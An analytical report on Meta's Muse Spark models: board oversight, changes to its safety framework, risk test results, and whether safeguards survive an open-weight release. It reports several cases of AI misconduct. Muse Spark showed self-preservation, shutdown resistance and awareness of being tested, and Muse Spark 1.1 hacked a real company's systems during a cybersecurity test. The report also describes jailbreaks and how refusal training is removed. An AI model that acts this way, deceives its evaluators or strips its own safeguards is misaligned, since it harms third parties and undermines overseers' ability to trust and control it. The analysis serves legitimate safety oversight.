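Management could train the model further until it passed, and the directors would have nothing to object to. It could instead ask them to raise the limit to 4%. They would have real power over that decision, since approving the criteria is the clearest part of their role. They might have a good reason to agree, for example if the test had counted harmless requests as dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that developers may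 update their policies as they learn more about the risks. But if the board raised the limit whenever a finished model failed it, the limit would do little to restrict releases. Outsiders could judge the change only if Meta published the old figure, the new one and the reason.

Management could also leave the limit at 2%, decide that 3% was close enough and release the model anyway. The directors would then report that it had failed, and Zuckerberg has not explained what would happen next. If Wang still had the final approval, the release could go ahead. The directors could protest or resign, but if the model had open weights, neither would remove the copies people had already downloaded.

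Meta could close most of this gap by requiring the independent directors to confirm in writing that a model meets the criteria before it is released. Zuckerberg would still control the votes, but he could no longer ignore the directors and would have to replace them publicly before releasing a model that failed the criteria.

### Oversight at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR listed twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies differ in who can enforce the policy against management.

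OpenAI's overseers have the strongest formal power over a single release. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Under terms OpenAI settled with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when a model meets the company's own thresholds. In the hypothetical case, it could stop the model at 1% as well as at 3%.

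Even a board with formal power may be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman did not control a majority of the votes, but the directors could not run the company without its employees.

Anthropic fits Zuckerberg's description of the industry better. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, chief executive Dario Amodei and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has adequate safeguards, then tell the board. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust also has the right to elect a majority of the directors. Amodei has wide authority over each release but does not choose the directors.

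On paper, Meta's directors would be more involved in individual releases than Anthropic's, because they would review every one. They would have less power than OpenAI's committee unless Meta lets them halt a release. Meta compares worst on who can replace the overseers, because it is the only one of the three companies whose chief executive can do so alone.

### Sharing unfinished models with the government

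Zuckerberg's proposal about government access is separate from the directors' role. He recommended an industry-wide policy of sharing intermediate training checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training. Meta did not commit to sharing its own checkpoints or set a date for starting.

The government already had a voluntary review programme. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for evaluation of their abilities and vulnerabilities, as OpenAI and Google already did. Zuckerberg published his alternative less than seven weeks later.

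Officials would start looking for weaknesses during training, so they might have repairs ready by the release date, and the company would not have to wait for them. Zuckerberg did allow for some delays, writing that if American labs were more than a few months ahead of foreign ones, taking longer to deal with new risks might lead to safer solutions.

But an early copy may not show what the finished model can do, because later training can make it much more capable, as it did with Muse Spark 1.3. Officials would need to test the final version too, which would bring back some of the delay Zuckerberg wants to avoid. Each copy held outside the company would also give thieves another target, although that matters less for a model whose weights the company intends to publish.

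Zuckerberg offered the government early use of the models and a chance to review them, but no veto. If officials found a serious danger in a checkpoint, they would need some other legal power to stop the release.

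## Meta's safety tests before the release

It is unclear whether Meta's directors or the government could stop a release, which makes Meta's own tests important. Based on these tests, in April 2026 Meta rated the first Muse Spark "high" for chemical and biological risk without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. Some of those safeguards run on Meta's servers, so Meta can't include them with downloadable weights. Six months later, Meta decided that a more capable version was safe to publish.

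### From "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations"

Meta issued its first rules for severe risks, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025 and said it expected to update them as the technology developed. It updated them on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark, and renamed them the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

Both versions sort models into three levels according to how dangerous they would be without safeguards, which Meta calls "mitigations". In April, Meta kept the levels' names but changed their consequences, as the change log attached to the new version shows.

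| Risk level before safeguards | Consequence in 2025 | Consequence since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Under the April rules, Meta can release a high-risk model if it adds safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" and verifies that they work. It can also keep developing a critical-risk model under similar conditions.

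Meta also made the upper levels easier to reach. The main test in 2025 was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning it would be the essential factor. Since April, a model has only had to "substantially contribute", meaning it would be a material factor. A model that helped someone correct failed steps in making a chemical weapon might meet the second standard but not the first, because a chemist could have given the same help.

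More models should therefore count as high-risk, but that rating is no longer labeled "do not release". It is hard to say whether the framework as a whole became stricter or looser. Muse Spark, which Meta launched a day later with a "high" rating before safeguards, might not have received that rating under the 2025 standard. Still, the new rule suited the model Meta was about to launch, and Meta probably had some of the model's test results while revising the rules.

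The April version added loss of control to the two earlier areas of risk, which were cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It also committed Meta to publishing a safety report, called a preparedness report, with each release of a frontier model.

When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it said that the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which succeeded these rules, covers "the most severe risks". Meta did not explain how the new thresholds for release differ from April's. The April framework still helps explain Meta's October verdict, but Meta may have changed important details.

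### What the tests look for

Meta begins with the catastrophes it wants to prevent and works out how a model might help cause them. In chemistry and biology, these range from unskilled people making known weapons to well-funded experts designing a new biological agent. In cybersecurity, they include a crippling attack on a large organization, the automatic discovery of serious flaws in popular software, and fraud on a huge scale. For loss of control, Meta asks whether it could lose the ability to judge a model before release or to monitor it afterwards.

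The cybersecurity tests have the clearest thresholds. Meta starts with simple "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a small practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten attempts at each exercise. If its success rate over ten attempts reaches 75% in any category of exercise, it goes on to harder tests. For a single exercise, a model with probability p of succeeding on each attempt reaches that mark when:

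1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75, so p ≈ 13%

Meta set the bar low so that the first stage would catch any model that might be dangerous. A model that reaches it is provisionally rated "high" and can't be deployed until Meta has finished the harder tests. The model can confirm that rating by breaking through a simulated company network from start to finish without setting off any alarms, or by producing a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software.

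For chemistry and biology, Meta compares a model's abilities with those of experts where it can, then tests how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests. One of these refusal tests is BioTIER, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when someone uses common tricks to get around its refusals. The second threshold is lenient, because a model could meet it while giving unsafe answers to 60% of such requests.

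Meta gives similar examples for loss of control. A model capable enough to need the check should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. It should also misbehave in no more than 50% of cases on Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether an agent acts against the people it works for.

### Extra tests for open weights

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post published with the first Muse Spark, says that the April standards apply to both open and closed models. The risk levels are the same for both, but Meta has to consider different attackers for each.

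Meta assumes that attackers can only send requests to a closed model, though they may be skilled at writing jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). Meta assumes they can also train an open-weight model further. Its testers therefore have to train an open-weight model in dangerous subjects themselves, to estimate how capable someone else could make it.

A model can therefore be safe enough to offer as a hosted service but not to publish. Suppose a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, and Meta relies on a separate program to block every question about nerve agents. The hosted service might qualify as "moderate or lower". If Meta published the weights, people could run the model without that program, so Meta would have to show that the model's own refusals would hold up if someone tried to train them away. This requirement is the most demanding part of the April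 framework for a release like Muse Spark Open.

The framework also commits Meta to updating a model's safety report promptly when circumstances materially change the risk. It gives as examples a closed model becoming open and a model's involvement in a major incident, both of which later happened in the Muse Spark line.

### The April report

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Meta's staff tested the model with and without safeguards and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

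Muse Spark scored 87.3% on ProtocolQA, a test of biology laboratory procedures, compared with 77.5% for GPT-5.4. It was weaker at using specialized software for biological design, averaging 46.2% to GPT-5.4's 58.5%. Meta decided it could not rule out that the model would contribute materially to a chemical or biological attack, and rated it "high" before safeguards. This cautious rating does not mean that anyone had shown the model could help build a working weapon.

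Meta also tested Muse Spark on the steps it considers bottlenecks for an attacker, and compared its scores with those of three open models it did not name. Higher scores mean greater ability.

| Bottleneck tests | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

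At least one open model was thus roughly as capable as Muse Spark on these tests in April. One could therefore argue that publishing Muse Spark would have added little danger. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* makes the related point that even the best safeguards on closed models provide little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available.

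Meta's framework is ambiguous about this argument. Its test is whether a catastrophe would be possible without general-purpose AI, so the existence of another dangerous model does not excuse a new one. But it also describes experiments that measure how much a model helps people compared with a control group that is allowed to use existing AI models. The argument is also weak because every developer can use it, so each new open model becomes part of the baseline that makes the next one look harmless.

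With its safeguards, Muse Spark refused or safely answered 98.0% of BioTIER's requests, the best result of the four models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.4%. On a test about chemical agents, Muse Spark scored 99.4%. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" and that it could offer the model in the Meta AI app.

Meta rated the model's cybersecurity risk "moderate or lower" even without safeguards. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the Cybench capture-the-flag exercises on the first attempt, well short of the 93.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6. It completed none of ten longer attack scenarios. Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for cybersecurity risks, came to a similar view in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In its tests, the model solved four of six hard or expert-level challenges at least once, but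 could not reliably combine such steps into a full attack.

The loss-of-control rating was also "moderate or lower", but Muse Spark misbehaved in 47.7% of cases on the Agentic Misalignment test, just under the 50% limit in Meta's example. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark showed some tendency to preserve itself and resist being shut down in controlled tests.

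Another test, PropensityBench, produced a more favorable result. It has 5,874 scenarios and puts a model under pressure, for example by limiting its resources, to see whether it chooses a harmful tool. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Muse Spark was less inclined to take harmful actions than other leading models.

Results like these are less reliable if a model knows it is being tested, since it may behave better than it would in normal use. Apollo Research, an independent testing organization, found that Muse Spark showed this awareness more often than any other model it had examined. Meta then found that the awareness affected behavior in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. It also admitted that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible, and that behavioral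 tests alone could not rule this out.

### The safeguards that stay on Meta's servers

Meta measured the 98.0% refusal rate on the whole deployed system, including the filters around the model, but a person who downloads the weights gets only the model. The table shows which of the safeguards Meta described in April would come with a download.

| Safeguard | Does it come with the weights? |
|---|---|
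| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Yes |
| Training the model to refuse | Yes, but users can train the model further |
| Guardrails that run around the product | No |
| Watching for repeated or long-term misuse | No |
| Blocking new jailbreaks after release | No, unless users install an updated version |

Monitoring is useful even if a model refuses nearly all dangerous requests. At a refusal rate of 98%, about two in every hundred still get an unsafe answer. Meta may notice and cut off someone who keeps rephrasing the same question on its service, but with a downloaded copy that person could try thousands of versions overnight without Meta knowing.

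Outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks before the April launch, and Meta had fixed most of them in Meta AI by the time it opened the model to the public. Meta could do the same for jailbreaks found later. If it released the model openly, it could still publish corrected weights, but an attacker would keep the old ones.

In an interview released on 13 May, Wang said that Muse Spark was "not suitable for open sourcing". His view is understandable given the April results, because Meta had relied partly on safeguards that would disappear in an open release. Wang was also one of two officials responsible for Meta's risk ratings, so his opinion carried unusual weight. But safety may not have been his only concern, since in October he also gave capability as a reason for keeping Meta's strongest models closed.

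Meta's next safety report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, covered a version of Muse Spark that Meta offered as a chat service within Meta AI. The company again could not rule out "high" chemical and biological risk before safeguards were applied, and it relied on the same measures to reduce that risk.

### Better at hacking and harder to misuse

When Meta opened its API in July, outside developers could connect Muse Spark 1.1 to their own tools and write their own instructions for it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) concentrates on the API because it gave users the most freedom. Meta could no longer rule out "high" cybersecurity risk before safeguards, and the chemical and biological rating remained "high". With safeguards in place, Meta rated both risks "moderate or lower".

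The figures below, all from the July report, show why the cybersecurity rating rose. They also show that the model became much more resistant to misuse.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises solved (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Software security tasks solved (CyberGym) | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| Long attack scenarios completed (CyScenarioBench) | 0.0% | 0.5% |
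| Jailbreaks that worked (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| Hidden instructions that worked (AgentDojo) | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment | 47.7% | 1.1% |

AgentDojo tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or web page. Muse Spark 1.0 was vulnerable enough to these attacks that it would have been a poor choice for an agent that reads emails from strangers. Version 1.1 was much safer, though it still trailed the best models in some situations.

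In April, Meta reported that jailbreak attacks on version 1.0 succeeded in 44.6% of cases on StrongREJECT v2. Its July report gave 25.2% for the same version, so Meta had evidently changed the test or how it ran it. The comparison within the July report is more useful, and a fall from 25.2% to 0.5% is too large to dismiss.

One July result is encouraging for an open release. Meta called the model without its surrounding filters "Muse Spark 1.1" and the complete service "Muse Spark 1.1 System". The BioTIER score listed for "Muse Spark 1.1" is 97.7%, almost the same as the deployed system's 98.0% in April. If Meta used its labels consistently, most of the refusals come from training, and an unmodified download would refuse nearly as often as the deployed system.

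We can learn little from this about a modified download. Meta's staff also made a "helpful-only" version without refusal training, so that they could measure the model's abilities without refusals interfering. A malicious user of open weights would want a similar version. They could not skip the refusal training as Meta did, but they could try to reverse it.

### The company that Muse Spark 1.1 hacked

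Zuckerberg's essay came "days after his model hacked another company", according to the headline of Chan and Ortutay's Fortune article. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, the immediate predecessor of the one Meta had just promised to open. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that it had broken into a company's systems and made changes there. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August, the day it launched Muse Spark 1.2, without naming the company.

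Meta was running a cybersecurity test of the model with Irregular. A letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes the test as a capture-the-flag exercise. The model should have had no internet connection, but a Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had left one open. Meta said in a statement carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service".

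Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Irregular denied that there had been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", Cyber Daily reported. A sandbox is a closed-off environment for running risky software. Fortune (2026) placed the breach in a series of similar admissions, including OpenAI's about the attack on Hugging Face.

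Irregular's distinction is fair but limited. OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment, while Muse Spark 1.1 used a connection that people had left open by mistake. But once online, it broke into a real company's systems. A model told to find a hidden flag by hacking may treat every computer it can reach as part of the exercise, which is dangerous in an agent that people run with real internet access.

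Meta tested the model's hacking ability more thoroughly than its containment. In July, Meta had already said that it could not rule out "high" cybersecurity risk before safeguards were applied, and the breach is consistent with that. The model got into a real company even though it had completed only 0.5% of the long attack scenarios. Organizations vary greatly in how well they protect themselves, so a model that fails against a well-defended practice network can succeed against a weaker target.

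The loss-of-control tests were not designed to catch a model attacking an outside company from a badly configured sandbox. The April framework lists a model escaping its limits only as an "emerging" risk, for which Meta considered the available tests too immature. The established tests measure whether a model can deceive its evaluators or evade monitoring, and a model could pass all of them and still carry out such an attack. The "moderate or lower" rating for loss of control therefore gave no assurance about this kind of accident.

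In the letter, the senator questioned Meta's containment, its ability to notice unusual behavior in real time, and its process for authorizing tests with reduced safeguards. Improvements in these areas would make Meta's own testing safer, but they would do less for an open-weight model, because everyone who runs one as an agent has to set up the containment themselves. A small company or a hobbyist can leave a connection open, just as a specialist testing firm can. In July, Meta advised its API customers to isolate the model's workspace and allow it only approved tools, and people running a downloaded copy have at least as much reason to do so.

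### Muse Glimmer's ratings

Glimmer's weights were the first Muse weights to reach the public, five days after Meta confirmed the breach. Meta had distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark and inferred its risk ratings from Muse Spark's. A small model distilled from another is usually less capable than the original, so Muse Spark's results give a reasonable upper limit for Glimmer's abilities.

Muse Spark's chemical and biological rating was "high" before safeguards, so showing that Glimmer was no more capable than Muse Spark would not be enough to justify a "moderate" rating. Meta would also need evidence that Glimmer was substantially weaker in chemistry and biology. Glimmer's low general score makes that likely but does not directly measure its ability in those subjects.

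Glimmer's refusal rate is harder to infer, and only tests on Glimmer itself can show it. A student model can learn its teacher's knowledge better than its tendency to refuse, depending on the examples it is trained on. Muse Spark's April refusal scores also reflected filters that don't come with the Glimmer download.

The April framework may not have required a full report on Glimmer. Apart from models with advanced abilities in a risk area, it covers those that took at least 10^26 operations to train. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, a 30-billion-parameter model would need an enormous amount of text to get there:

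10^26 ÷ (6 × 30 billion) ≈ 560 trillion tokens

That is about 14 times what Meta used for Llama 4 Scout, so Glimmer would have counted as a frontier model only if Meta thought its abilities were dangerous enough.

### What changed between May and October

Meta's safety case for Muse Spark Open takes up three short paragraphs of its October announcement. Meta said it did extra safety training because open weights have "their own considerations". It reported that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". The announcement contains no safety scores and refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

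Meta had used almost the same sentence about the closed Muse Spark on 8 April. Five weeks later, Wang called that model unsuitable for open release. A model can therefore have what Meta considers strong safeguards and still be too dangerous to release openly, so the October sentence doesn't establish whether Muse Spark 1.2 was safe enough.

Wang's statement in May does not strictly contradict the October release, because it was about the first Muse Spark, whose weights Meta has never released. But the later version was more capable, so something else must have changed to make the release acceptable.

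The best-documented change is in the model's training. Version 1.1 was far harder to jailbreak than version 1.0, and Muse Spark Open had further safety training beyond what Meta did for version 1.2. For people who run the model without modifying it, this probably makes up for much of the protection lost without Meta's filters. The training does not solve the harder problem in the April framework, which is that someone could train the model to stop refusing.

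Meta might also have found that the model had less knowledge of weapons than its predecessors, perhaps because the training data was filtered more strictly. That would be the most reassuring explanation, because adding missing knowledge to a model is harder than removing its refusals. But the earlier results give no sign of it. In April, Meta rated chemical and biological risk "high" before safeguards, and the July report found somewhat greater ability on many of the tests.

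The new framework may also treat open models differently from April's. If it is more lenient, Muse Spark Open could have met its thresholds without being any safer. If it is stricter, meeting them is stronger evidence of safety than it would have been in April.

Meanwhile, other developers had released open models with better general scores, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. This reduced the extra danger Meta's release posed, at least from attackers willing to use Chinese models. But general scores do not show which model is most useful for a biological attack, so Meta would need a direct comparison like the one with the three unnamed models in April.

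The most likely reasons for Meta's change of position are improved refusals, stronger competitors, and the commercial and political motives it already had for opening a model. The full evaluation report that Meta promised would help test this explanation, but it is unclear whether Meta has published it. Under the April framework, such reports should give a model's risk rating before safeguards, the reasons for releasing it, and evidence that its safeguards were adequate. For Muse Spark Open, that evidence should include how often the model still refused after Meta's testers tried to train the refusals out of it.

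## Whether safeguards last once weights are public

Anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open can try to train it to stop refusing, as Meta's April rules asked its own testers to do. Research on other open models suggests that a determined person with enough computing power would succeed. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start seems to last longer, but the best evidence for this comes from small models, and this approach does little against some kinds of misuse.

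### What a developer loses

Meta's filters, monitoring and account bans do not apply to copies of the model that people run themselves. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, which helps honest users, but anyone running the model can switch them off.

The developer also can't withdraw a flawed model once its weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

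Meta could take Muse Spark Open off its Hugging Face page, which would make the model harder for casual users to find. But Unsloth already offers a compressed copy on a separate page, and people who have downloaded either version would keep it.

Hosting companies keep some control. The seven that offered Muse Spark Open on the first day can monitor and ban their customers, and most people will use the model through a host because the hardware to run it themselves is so expensive. Much ordinary misuse would therefore still pass through hosts' servers. But each host sets its own rules, and people who most want to avoid detection have the strongest reason to run the model privately.

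Honest users can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues note that even harmless further training can make a model more likely to do harmful things. A company that trains Muse Spark Open on its customer service records might make it refuse less often without noticing. Meta encourages developers to customize the model, and PyTorch released software for this on the same day. Anyone who uses it should repeat their safety tests afterwards.

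### Why refusals are easy to undo

A model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. It learns to refuse later, from far fewer examples. This later training mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge rather than removing it, so a little more training can make the model use that knowledge again.

Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by how many steps of further training it survives. Each step processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the model's weights once. According to Casper and colleagues, ordinary refusal training and methods meant to make a model "unlearn" a subject have consistently failed within dozens of steps. The best methods designed to resist tampering last several hundred steps in independent tests. Their inventors often report far better results, which is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own figures. Methods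 that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

Muse Spark Open's size makes its safeguards somewhat harder to remove, because retraining a model with 816 billion parameters takes even more hardware than running it. But only one person has to remove them and share the result. People have already published thousands of open text models that they retrained to disable the safeguards.

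### Keeping the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safeguards hold up better if a model never learns the dangerous material. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Some models saw all the data, and others saw a version without text about biological threats.

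The filter began with a list of suspicious terms. About 8% of the pretraining documents contained two or more of them, and the strictest version of the filter removed all of those documents. A milder version used a small language model to check flagged documents from the last part of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, so compute is not much of an obstacle.

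The team then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the team left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, where the models could not compare the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

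The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on 305 million tokens of biology text for about 10,000 steps. The models still resisted substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining.

That is a large improvement, but it would not stop a patient attacker. The added text was tiny compared with the original training data:

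305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons would probably be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear how much of a barrier the difficulty of getting such material is.

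Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a fact it never learned if someone puts a document containing that fact into the conversation. The team therefore tried combining filtering with circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous material. The table shows how the defences performed.

| Defence | Against further training | Against supplied documents | Against both together |
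|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Weak | Strong | Failed |
| Filtering | Strong, up to about 10,000 steps | Weak | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Strong | Strong | Failed |

The weakness against supplied documents would matter for a model like Muse Spark Open, which Meta trained to browse the web and which accepts a million tokens at once. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right documents could also read them without a model. This is reassuring for simple facts, but less so for a research paper that a beginner could not understand alone.

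Filtering training data seems to work for specialized scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of the data, but it has not worked well for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Muse Spark 1.2 is meant mainly for programmers, so Meta would struggle to remove knowledge of software flaws from it.

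### Assuming the safeguards will fail

Before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that someone would remove the safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous the model would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff retrained the model to make it as harmful as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

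The staff first trained the model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

One biology test shows why a refusal score alone is little evidence of what an open model can do. Human experts score about 20% on its written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version of gpt-oss with its safeguards scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the hostile retraining it beat the experts. It still did worse than they did at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so the high score did not mean that it could replace a skilled biologist.

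The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. That comparison mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help beginners create known biological threats.

Hostile training added little to the model's hacking ability. The model had never refused OpenAI's hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing provided useful information only 4% of the time, and neither version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the retrained model did not reach the "High" level in either area.

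Wallace and colleagues also found a reason for caution about filtering. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for dangerous biology and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. The most likely explanation for the difference from *Deep Ignorance* is that OpenAI filtered less thoroughly, but larger models may also learn more from whatever slips through. If so, the *Deep Ignorance* results may not apply to Muse Spark Open, which is more than a hundred times the size of the models in that study.

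Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was still the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running such tests before release.

### What Meta has said about Muse Spark Open

Meta said in October that it had given the model "additional safety post-training". Safeguards added at this stage, after pretraining, have proved the easiest to undo. The announcement does not mention filtering or tests of the model after hostile retraining, though it refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

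Meta probably filtered the training data to some extent. In April, it listed filtering among the protections for the first Muse Spark, and it may well have filtered the data for later versions too. How thoroughly it filtered matters more. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers, including Meta, had mentioned filtering without giving precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Meta could not rule out "high" chemical and biological risk in versions 1.0 and 1.1 before safeguards were applied, so any filtering of their training data had not removed enough to exclude that risk.

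Meta is also unlikely to have filtered the pretraining data specifically for the open release. Developers have to filter that data before they train the base model, and Meta built Muse Spark Open from version 1.2, which customers were already using.

Meta's April framework required testers to retrain open-weight models in dangerous subjects, a test similar to OpenAI's. If Meta kept that rule, it has results it could publish. They would be more informative than another refusal score because they would show how capable the model could become in those subjects if a malicious user retrained it.

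The results might be less reassuring for Meta than OpenAI's were. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was not very dangerous even without safeguards. Meta could not say that about Muse Spark 1.1, which it rated "moderate or lower" only after counting the safeguards. Someone who retrains an open model can largely undo the effect of those safeguards. Unless Muse Spark Open contains less information about weapons than its predecessor, or its refusals are unusually hard to remove, the rating before safeguards is the better guide to the capabilities a skilled attacker would have.

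### Outside tests

As of early December 2026, no government institute or independent research group appeared to have published a safety evaluation of Muse Spark Open. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and Irregular, had examined the first Muse Spark, and Meta had run the University of Maryland's PropensityBench on it. That benchmark measures a tendency, the kind of trait that further training changes most easily.

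Those results are a poor substitute for tests of the open version, because Meta has changed the model since then and none of the earlier tests covers what someone could do by retraining it. The most useful outside study would repeat OpenAI's procedure and compare the result with retrained versions of the main Chinese models.

Researchers no longer need Meta's permission to test the model, which is a safety benefit of an open release. They can examine the weights and publish what they find, as they did after DeepSeek released R1. The main obstacle is cost, since a university group would have to rent a large server to run Muse Spark Open and much more computing power to retrain it. Meta could help by paying for independent tests, though it would have been better to do so before the release, when it could still have acted on the results.

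### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already cause with existing technology, including other open models. If an attacker can already download an equally useful model, publishing another may change very little.

OpenAI gave this idea more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier, closed models because it could not meaningfully intervene after release. It found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI had retrained only gpt-oss to be harmful, so the comparison probably overstated its relative danger.

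The argument is fairly strong for Muse Spark Open. An attacker who wanted the most capable free model could already download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 and had little reason to wait for Meta's. Someone planning a serious crime is also unlikely to avoid those models because they are Chinese, as a bank might.

Meta's model could still have an advantage in a particular subject, as the first Muse Spark did over three open models on chemical threats in April. Both Meta's models and their open rivals have improved since, so the order may have changed. Muse Spark Open is also less than a third of the size of Kimi K3, so it is cheaper to run and retrain. That could make it more useful to an attacker with a limited budget, even if Kimi K3 is the better model.

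Relying on marginal risk for release after release can also let the total risk build up. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is regardless of what else exists. OpenAI could point to reassuring results on both measures. Meta's case, from what it has published, seems to depend much more on marginal risk.

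The same reasoning reduces the benefits of a release, because if Chinese models already give attackers most of what Muse Spark Open offers, they give defenders most of it too. Meta's strongest reply is that some defenders, such as government contractors, may not be allowed to use Chinese models, a restriction few attackers face. The release could protect those organizations a good deal more while adding only a little danger.

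### Open models in defenders' hands

After the July 2026 break-in, closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so the company used open models instead. This is the best recent example of open models helping a defender. In the essay Meta published in August, Zuckerberg cited the incident as a case of a company using open models to "patch vulnerabilities". Investigating an attack is different from repairing the flaw behind it, but a security team needs to do both quickly.

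The closed models' safeguards probably failed here because records of an attack contain the attacker's commands. A filter can detect dangerous material but can't easily determine whether a criminal or a victim sent it. With an open model, the security team can make that judgment itself and keep its confidential records in-house.

Lasting safeguards can also block legitimate uses, because the features that make an open model helpful in an emergency also make it hard to keep from criminals. If Muse Spark Open had refused all requests involving attack code, and nobody could train it to accept them, it would have been useless to Hugging Face that week. The conflict is probably less severe in biology, where far fewer people need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens for their work.

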